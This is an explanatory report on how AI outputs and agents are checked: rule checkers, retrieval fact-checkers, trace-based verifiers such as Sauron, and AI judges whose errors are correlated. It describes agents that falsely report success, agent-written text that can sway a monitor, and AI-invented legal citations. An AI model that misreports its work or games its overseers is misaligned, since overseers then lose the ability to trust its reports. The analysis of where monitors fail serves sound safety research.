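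These figures are rough. Only 24 of the credit agent's conditions counted as needing judgement, and 20 of those were marked in its rules as needing both a fixed check and a judge. A language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text. The models tested are also well behind the current frontier. Rhodes doubts that more capable ones would solve the problem, but the main evidence is that a reasoning model with just 14 billion parameters over-claimed more than any of the others on the agent's rules.

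Rhodes also describes the choice between a program and a judge as one made anew for every action. But the need for judgement depends on the condition, as Rhodes says too, so people could label each condition once and store the labels. That might take a day for 73 conditions, but it would be much harder for a firm subject to thousands of regulations that keep changing. In either case, whoever assigns the labels has to understand all the rules, including those that only a judge can apply. An overseer made of narrow checkers therefore still depends on broad understanding, though a person can supply it in advance.

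### No program can judge every program

Even a precise rule can be impossible to check in advance if it concerns what a program will do, and agents often write code and then run it. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour, as opposed to text, and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply this to guardrails, showing that no guardrail that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete for such a property.

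No checker can always tell whether a program would delete a hospital's records. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, deletes the records if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "dangerous". Either verdict would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is always right.

A program can be hard to certify even if it doesn't refer to the checker. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture.

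With a time limit, the overseer can answer the question by running the program in isolation for that long and seeing what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would.

Rice's theorem doesn't favour either side in the dispute about narrow overseers, because it applies to any checker that is itself a program, including a frontier language model. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as those Claude wrote for open-source libraries, and it doesn't give an error rate. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker.

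For many rules, an overseer can avoid the problem by watching actions instead of predicting them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it can see and stop every action. The airline's program only has to recognise an incoming request to cancel a flight that has already left, not predict whether the agent will ever make one.

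Rule checkers work less well if one of the agent's permitted tools can run any code. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools then gives little protection, because the agent can pass a dangerous program to an approved tool as data. The checker would also have to watch what that program does, and most of the program's actions, such as opening a file, are harmful only in some circumstances. General-purpose agents usually have such a tool, so it is harder to write good rules for them.

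### The cost of rejecting too much

One reply to Rice's theorem is that an overseer needs only to be sound. It can reject every program it can't show to be safe, even if some are harmless. In Pérez-Acle's more precise version, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it doesn't matter whether other harmless programs are on the list. If an agent's whole job is to produce fifty standard reports, a list of fifty approved programs is enough.

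A rule checker blocks more useful work when the agent's tasks are more varied. Amer and colleagues assume that the model could produce any text. They prove that if no program can decide whether an output breaks a rule, a checker that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A company can't use this result to predict how often its checker will block something useful.

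Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a sound checker rejects those 10 along with 5% of the harmless ones. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each of the roughly 510 rejected actions, that takes 17 hours a day. Because nearly all of them are harmless, reviewers may start approving them without looking properly, and some of the harmful actions the checker rejected would then get through.

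An overseer with a fallible judge has to trade off missed violations against blocked harmless actions. Ray shows that the information available to a judge limits how good this tradeoff can be, and that combining judges that use the same information can't overcome the limit. Blocking also changes what an agent tries next, so records from an agent that ran without the gate don't reliably predict how the gate will perform.

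Rejections can be dangerous too. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking permitted information may withhold a warning or remedy someone needs. A rule that stops a hospital's agent from sending any patient data outside the hospital will prevent some leaks, but it will also block a message telling an outside pharmacist that a patient is allergic to penicillin.

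## Checking claims against retrieved sources

A rule checker can block a hospital's message to an outside pharmacist, but it can't tell whether the message names the right allergy, because that requires looking at the patient's record. A *retrieval checker* looks up documents or records and compares an AI system's claims with them, so it can catch some of the invented information that no fixed rule can ban.

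### How a retrieval checker works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into one verdict on the answer.

SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses a language model and a search engine to check claims against retrieved sources. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a similar system that uses small language models and can search again after reviewing its initial evidence.

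Each step can introduce errors. Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. "If the tenant gave notice, the landlord is liable" doesn't assert that the tenant gave notice or that the landlord is liable, but splitting it could produce both claims. A claim can also lose its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim about a John Smith's view of government regulation. If the original sentence was about one industry and the extracted claim omits the industry, a search may find Smith taking the opposite view on AI or healthcare, and the checker will call a correct claim false.

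Putting the context back can leave a claim with two facts, and if the checker rejects it, nobody can tell which fact was wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found this problem in about 1.7% of the claims that SAFE's method rewrote, compared with 9.6% for a simpler method.

The search may miss the right document, or no such document may exist. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) gives the example of a claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Professional fact-checkers had no source proving that vaccine production would spare the sharks, so they rebutted the assumptions behind the claim. A program that only looks for a passage contradicting the claim would not find one.

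In the third step, the checker can misread the evidence. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *ThinknCheck* that their small checker sometimes accepted a claim because the claim reused the document's words. A checker with this fault could accept the claim "The court held the landlord liable" when the document reads "the court declined to hold the landlord liable", because the two share nearly all their words.

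Combining the verdicts is difficult even if each one is right. An overseer can reject any answer with an unsupported claim, which penalizes long answers, or it can report the share of claims with support, which gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a misspelt street name. A more basic problem is that splitting a claim may not preserve its truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees it does.

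### A legal paragraph with four claims

Suppose an AI system writes this paragraph for a tenant who fell on a broken stair inside her flat. All the cases are imaginary.

> In *Harlow v. Penn*, the court held that landlords must inspect stairs every year. In *Ortiz v. Dale*, it held that a tenant can claim without having reported the fault. Last week, in *Reed v. Moss*, a county court awarded damages to a tenant hurt by a loose handrail. In *Lane v. Cole*, the state's highest court held a landlord liable for a fall on a broken stair.

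*Harlow* doesn't exist. *Ortiz* is a real case, but the court held that the tenant must report the fault first. The claim about *Reed* is correct, but the ruling is too recent to be in the database. The claim about *Lane* is also correct, but the paragraph leaves out that the court limited its ruling to shared staircases, which makes the tenant's case look much stronger than it is.

| Case | Problem | Citation lookup | Fuller retrieval checker |
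|---|---|---|---|
| *Harlow* | The case doesn't exist | Flags it | Flags it |
| *Ortiz* | The court held the opposite | Passes it | Flags it, if it finds and understands the ruling |
| *Reed* | None | Flags it by mistake | Flags it by mistake, unless it finds the ruling elsewhere |
| *Lane* | The paragraph omits the limit on the ruling | Passes it | Passes it, because the claim is accurate |

The lookup catches one of the three errors and raises one false alarm. The fuller checker catches at most two. It might catch the omission if asked how the landlord's lawyer would reply, but that question is much broader than whether a source supports a claim.

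Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the court database CourtListener, sets similar limits on what its own tools should be used for. Its lookup service matches citations against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find, including real decisions that the database is missing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends the lookup only for catching fake citations. Someone still has to read each case carefully to catch misstatements, and a lawyer needs a *citator*, a service that tracks what happened to each decision, to find cases that a later court has overturned. A lawyer who knows the client also has to check whether an argument concedes too much.

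A dispute in Delaware shows how an error can move outside a narrow checker's scope. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the opposing lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that searched the cited ruling for each quotation could have caught the first version, but it would have had no quotations to search for in the second.

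### Invented citations in court filings

The database of court cases that Yeomans cites belongs to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that an AI system made up, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

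New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the drop, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The figures for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

Fabricated citations are the most common type of hallucination in case law incidents, but Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations as frequent. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its own citations were real, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. A lookup that checks only whether a case exists would cover 10 of these 18, or 56%.

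That figure describes a single brief, but there are two reasons to think a lookup catches a smaller share of all legal errors than the database suggests. A judge or an opponent can discover an invented case by failing to find it, while a misdescribed one may go unnoticed. And as models get better at citing real cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be kinds a lookup can't detect.

Lookups are still worth running because they take little effort and people often skip them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them.

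### Small checkers and frontier models

A model can misreport a document even when it has the right one. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. So the third step, deciding whether a text supports a claim, matters as much as the search.

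*MiniCheck* (2024) showed early on that a small model could do this step well. Its checker, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers trained the checker to detect realistic factual errors constructed by GPT-4. They also combined existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that researchers still use. Each item pairs a document with a claim that people have labelled as supported or not.

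The benchmark's usual score is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) ÷ 2

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, as does one that guesses.

In 2026, Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck, a model with one billion parameters, on about 24,000 examples in which GPT-4o-mini had reasoned its way to the correct label. ThinknCheck writes a short argument before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, while a later version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters scored 77.4%. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, but it is an old model and, unlike ThinknCheck, was not trained on the benchmark's development data. The same small model scored 57.5% when trained to give only the verdict.

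Results outside the training domain were much worse. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the larger MiniCheck scored exactly 50%, no better than chance, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%. The researchers also turned school mathematics problems into documents and claims. For example, a document might say that a baker made 12 trays of 8 rolls and sold 70, with the claim that 26 were left. MiniCheck judged 51.3% of these claims correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%, barely better than chance. Both checkers could recognise what a document stated, but could rarely tell that a number followed from it.

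Adding about a thousand training examples from science and arithmetic raised ThinknCheck's score to 66.4% on SciFact and 61.0% on the arithmetic claims. It also raised the score on LLM-AggreFact from 78.1% to 79.2%. A checker that covers more subjects can therefore improve on its original task, at least when the added examples are related.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. Its checker asks up to three models from different companies about each part of a claim. Two are commercial decision models like Jev, and the third is a general-purpose frontier model. A fixed formula combines the answers, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. The table compares each model working alone with the whole system on 2,992 claims from the benchmark.

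| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Out of 100 unsupported claims, the decision models let through about 33 and the frontier model about 21. A buyer who saw only the balanced accuracies, which are within about two points of one another, would miss this difference and might choose the cheapest model. Part of the difference may come from Hobbs and Hinson's decision to count a probability of 50% or more as support. With a stricter threshold, the decision models would catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones.

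Splitting the text before checking it had mixed effects. One of the 11 datasets pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, which often contain a single wrong detail. The first decision model, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked one sentence at a time. But on claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the decision model. It often rejected fair paraphrases and claims that included one trivial detail not found in the source.

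GauntletScore also contains a very narrow checker, a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Its effect on balanced accuracy is unclear because unsupported claims are much rarer in the benchmark. Determining whether two numbers refer to the same thing is much harder than comparing them.

False rejections add up in long answers. On the full benchmark, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims. If its errors on different claims were independent, it would accept every claim in an answer with ten supported claims only about 14% of the time (0.819¹⁰). An overseer that rejected an answer whenever GauntletScore rejected one of its claims would then reject most good answers of that length.

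Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep the models' identities secret but have published the system's verdict on every claim. They switched off retrieval for the test because the benchmark supplies the document. In everyday use the checker has to find the right document first, so these detection rates are probably optimistic. On questions written by experts, even the leading systems scored only about 60%.

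### Narrow question, broad ability

A retrieval checker has a narrow output and answers one kind of question, but the question can be about any subject. To decide whether a ruling supports a claim, it has to handle paraphrase, negation, arithmetic and the subject of the ruling. MiniCheck's scores on science and arithmetic suggest that checkers do worse without this ability. In GauntletScore, the two decision models settled only about 20% of the claims by themselves, though they were correct on 98.7% of those, and the system sent the rest to the frontier model.

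In RTInsights, Yeomans asks for a separate record of what is true, which retrieval supplies. But he also rules out using another language model as the overseer, and in all of these systems a language model interprets the record. The evidence can therefore be independent of the checked system even if its interpretation isn't. If the checked system misinterpreted *Ortiz* because of an ambiguous sentence in the ruling, a similar model may make the same mistake when it checks the claim.

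### Checking an agent against a record of its work

Retrieved documents can't show whether an AI agent did what it says it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to track their February spending and update a report on their savings for a house. If the agent replies, "Done, report updated," someone has to check that claim against what happened.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Sauron for this purpose. Sauron uses the *trace*, which lists the agent's messages, its tool requests and the tools' replies, and the *final state*, which consists of the files and data the agent left behind. It also gets a list of requirements, such as that the Amazon total in the agent's report match the account data.

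One language model searches the records and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. In the savings example, it finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved. A separate step checks each claim against its source. A program compares exact values, and another call to a language model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage, judges anything that needs interpretation. Sauron may mark a requirement as met only if verified claims support this, and it keeps a list of the evidence. If it can't settle a requirement before its budget runs out, it marks the requirement as unmet.

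Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out as a personal assistant. People had labelled 2,586 requirements as met or unmet. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of those it marked as unmet really were. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival and 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's final reply.

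The researchers then planted faults in other recordings, including false reports of success and actions that silently failed. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean recordings. Two rival judges detected only 84% and 74% of the faults, even with the full trace. They were especially bad at detecting contradictions between the agent's account and the final state.

Sauron did less well on TRAIL, a benchmark of real errors by other agents, but still did better than its rivals. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it located 73% of the errors in one set of traces and 43% in a set from programming tasks. In the programming set, it correctly identified both the location and type of error in only 10% of cases. TRAIL gives the checker no final state, and it provides a list of 21 general error types instead of requirements for the particular task. This is a harder job, and probably closer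 to what an overseer faces when nobody has written down what the agent had to do.

Sauron's accuracy depends heavily on the trace. Removing it lowered F1 by 0.15, far more than removing any other part. The narrowest component, the program that compares exact values, contributed the least to accuracy. Replacing it with a language model made no measurable difference, while removing the language model that judges interpretive claims lowered F1 by 0.03.

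Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that Sauron can check only evidence that is reliably recorded and accessible. If an agent copied a file through a program that keeps no log, the trace would look the same as if it had never touched the file. Agents also write some of the record, and text that an agent wrote to sway Sauron could still mislead it. The researchers haven't tested Sauron against an agent trained to exploit it, which it would face if developers used its verdicts in training.

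### Where coverage ends

A retrieval checker can't confirm a new finding, because no source contains it yet. When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, a search of the existing literature would have found no more support for a correct new theorem than for an invented one. A proof checker can tell the two apart, but most new findings, such as an unexpected side effect of a drug, have no formal proof. An overseer that rejects every claim without a source will reject these findings along with invented ones.

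Wrong and outdated sources cause the opposite error, where the checker accepts a false claim because a document supports it. A database can hold both an old ruling and the one that overturned it, much as a language model can accept both an old fact and its replacement. Invented references make this worse, because once a paper with a hallucinated citation is online, a checker that searches the web could find the citation and take it as evidence that the cited work exists.

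Some conclusions have no single source because they draw on many documents. "No appeal court in this state has held a landlord liable for a fall inside a tenant's flat" may be true, but no one ruling supports it. The checker would need to collect every relevant ruling, read each correctly, and have some assurance that the collection was complete. Conclusions from figures are easier to check. If one company filing gives a profit of £40 million and the next gives £50 million, a program can confirm growth of 25%. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin that checks financial claims against filed data with a logic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92 of them.

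Omissions get past a checker that looks only at what the answer contains. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that when several language models discussed a news story, accounts that kept fewer facts were more often misleading. The correlation was only moderate because it also mattered which facts were lost. Losing a caveat or counterevidence could make the remaining true facts misleading. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews seldom change the topic and usually distort the perspective, so checking that the preview matches the article's topic wouldn't help much. The legal paragraph omits a limit stated in *Lane*, the ruling that the checker retrieves, but the checker still has to recognise that the limit matters to a tenant who fell inside her own flat.

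Retrieval checkers can't assess value judgements. In normal use, GauntletScore sensibly lists statements it classifies as opinions or forecasts without scoring them. Suppose the landlord offers the tenant $20,000 and the AI system advises her to accept. A retrieval checker can confirm what other tenants received for similar injuries, but not whether she would rather have the money now than spend two years in court for the chance of more.

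## Specialist judges, general judges and shared errors

A developer can ask an AI judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, whether the tenant should take $20,000 now, even though no document can settle the question. Such a judge will give a verdict on almost anything. It can be a general model used without further training or a specialist trained further to judge.

Researchers have tested two arguments for a narrow overseer, and neither holds as a general rule. The first is that a specialist should be more reliable at its own job. The second is that a judge as broad as the system it checks should share that system's failures.

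### Marking answers against a key

An AI judge's task is easiest when it is given the right answer and only needs to decide whether another model's answer matches. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared specialist and general judges on this task. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer. The language model QwQ-32B answered the questions, and subject experts marked its answers. The researchers then compared each judge's verdicts with the experts'.

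A judge that only compares a response's text with the answer key can reject a correct answer. In one physics question, the key gives a particle's path as y = (2/3)x − 20/3, while QwQ-32B's answer was x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line.

The table shows some of the results when each judge read the whole solution but had to give its verdict immediately. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that the judge accepted.

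| Judge | Accuracy, all subjects | Recall, all subjects | Accuracy, mathematics | Recall, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist (9 billion parameters) | 91.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| Large general model (32 billion) | 85.3% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Small general model (7 billion) | 83.5% | 93.7% | 78.2% | 92.0% |

Specialisation helped here. Even the smallest specialist, with half a billion parameters, reached 89% accuracy, beating a general model 64 times its size.

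But the best specialist rejected nearly half of the correct mathematics answers, while the small general model accepted 92% of them. Since the general model had higher recall but lower accuracy, it must also have accepted more wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is usually the worse fault in everyday use, but rejecting correct answers also does harm in training, because it teaches a model to avoid correct answers written in an unusual form.

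The recall figures may contain errors. Li and colleagues also tested the judges with room to write out their reasoning, and the recall figures of the smallest and the best specialist swapped between the two tests, which looks like a copying error. The best specialist's recall may actually be 89% overall and 65% in mathematics, still below the small general model's. The general model's recall in chemistry and in physics also differed by more than 11 points between the tests, yet its accuracy in each subject stayed the same to two decimal places. That would be a strange coincidence, so the accuracy figures are the safer guide.

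The best specialist's accuracy also varied between fields, from 96% in chemistry and 94% in physics to 90% in biology and 83% in mathematics. Li and colleagues describe this as limited transfer across fields and say that specialists adapt badly to unfamiliar ways of writing an answer. Learning from marked examples that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same thing does not help a judge rearrange an equation. Part of the drop in mathematics is probably due to the subject itself, because the general models also did poorly there. Their results were even more uneven across fields. The large one in the table reached 95% in physics, better than the specialist, but 61% in biology.

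When allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the general model Qwen3-14B scored 91.1%, about the same as the best specialist's 90.9%, and it beat that specialist in mathematics (85.4% against 82.8%). It was the only one of nine general models to match the specialist, and the larger Qwen3-32B reached only 85%. So a specialist can give good verdicts quickly and with little compute, but a well-chosen general model can match it if given longer to reason.

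The models in *VerifyBench* are now old. Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 comparison of decision models with a frontier model covered a different task, but it showed little sign of a large advantage for specialists.

### When the answer key is wrong

A judge that compares answers with a key depends on the key being correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. The researchers asked for numerical answers because using a language model to check whether two formulas were equivalent would have added another source of error.

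OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers initially thought it had got several others wrong too, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4 problems in 100 and a model is wrong on 2 others. A program that perfectly compares the model's answers with the key will reject six answers, four of which are right. As models improve, a growing share of the rejections will come from mistakes in the key.

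If an expert and a model make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, because the answers match and nobody has a reason to look again. This could happen in *TheoPhysEval*, since some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of several physics benchmarks that separates these possibilities. A physicist who knows the subfield first decides whether the question is well posed and the reference solution correct. If both are sound, the physicist then decides whether the model or the grader was wrong. The audit therefore uses a much broader checker to correct a narrow one's mistakes.

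### The arithmetic of shared errors

Outside a test there is usually no answer key, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. It therefore matters whether the judge makes mistakes on the same cases as the system it checks.

Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10 cases in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only one case. If they go wrong on exactly the same cases, both are wrong about ten. In between,

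share that both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each judge and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they fall on the same cases. With r = 0.5, both are wrong about 5.5 cases in 100. The second judge then catches fewer than half of the first one's errors, although unrelated errors would have let it catch nine in ten.

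Each judge is 90% accurate in all of these cases, so a developer can't learn which case applies by testing the judges separately. The same arithmetic works when one of the two is the system being checked.

When two models both get a case wrong, the shared error does less damage if their answers differ, because the overseer can tell from the disagreement that at least one is wrong. This can't happen with yes-or-no verdicts, since two wrong verdicts on the same case must be identical.

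### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence predates language models. Engineers had proposed that several teams separately write the same program, then run all the versions together and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had to work without discussing the project. The researchers ran the 27 resulting programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

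The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same mistakes without any contact. For example, the program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot about 180°. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults the researchers analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university can't explain them.

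Knight and Leveson suggest that uneven difficulty, the cause Littlewood and Rushby point to, may be part of the explanation. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones.

Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one application and doesn't mean that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused them of making inaccurate statements. The method was expensive, so interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. The AI-written launch programs that Ron and colleagues tested failed together about four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The figure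 for the students' programs was ten times, but the two sets of programs also differed in number and reliability.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for systems whose failures must be extremely rare, neither experiments nor engineers' judgement can justify assuming that failures are independent.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

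Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one with four-option questions, two models chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

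Nearly all models can choose the same plausible but wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this does to AI judges. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are accurate, since accurate models agree on most questions anyway. Their measure is

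similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 49% and both would choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they really agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.24 ÷ 0.48 = 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

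Nine judges, given no answer key, then marked written answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that a judge accepts answers that match its own, so it passes mistakes it shares with the other model.

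Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend is worrying for anyone planning to use one frontier model to check another. But it doesn't support the premise that breadth causes shared failures, because the less capable models were also general language models, and their mistakes were less alike.

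### Panels with fewer opinions than members

One response to unreliable judges is to use more of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right over 99.9% of the time.

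A standard formula turns the average correlation r into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

With nine judges and r = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The judges may have done better on some of the 51 pairs than it appears, because Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagreed about the harder pairs.

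Shared errors also weaken Weaver's estimates and the unanimous verdicts in Rhodes's test, but panels can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops. Together they provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than any single judge.

### A weaker judge with different mistakes

In the newest measurements, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

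The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Both groups are general language models, so a judge can be as broad as another system without sharing most of its errors. This refutes the premise about shared failures as a universal rule, although the premise describes frontier models from different companies fairly well.

Does this make the small model a better second judge? Its errors are different, but it makes many more of them. The small models were right on only about 66% of the pairs. Suppose a frontier model with 92% accuracy judges 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong. Treating the average figures as if they described individual models gives roughly the following:

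| Second judge | First judge's errors it catches | Right verdicts it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 |
| Small open model | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 |

The small model catches 12 more errors but raises 272 more false alarms. If a person has to review every disagreement, the extra catches aren't worth the extra work unless a missed error would do serious harm. The ideal second judge would combine the frontier model's accuracy with the small model's independence, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that such judges are becoming rarer.

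The same tradeoff applies to panels. On these 400 pairs, a vote among the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of six frontier and five small models was right 91.5% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier models were hardly better than the small ones, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the frontier panel 68.0%. Combining judges that make different mistakes seems to help most when no judge is much more accurate than the rest.

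### Relatives and strangers

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a checker needs to be stronger than the system it checks or only different from it. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without having to write anything. The researchers calculate the probability that the second model assigns to the words of the answer. An improbable answer is more likely to be wrong.

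The reported figure is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the average was 0.73. The first model's uncertainty about its own answers gave only 0.60, mainly because a model can be confidently wrong.

Using a stronger checker made no clear difference on MMLU. Six pairs of same-sized models from different families averaged 0.74, and nine pairs with a larger checker averaged 0.72. On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself, pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78 and those with a small difference averaged 0.59. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a checker of similar strength may lack the same facts as the model it checks, so it doesn't assign a low probability to a false answer.

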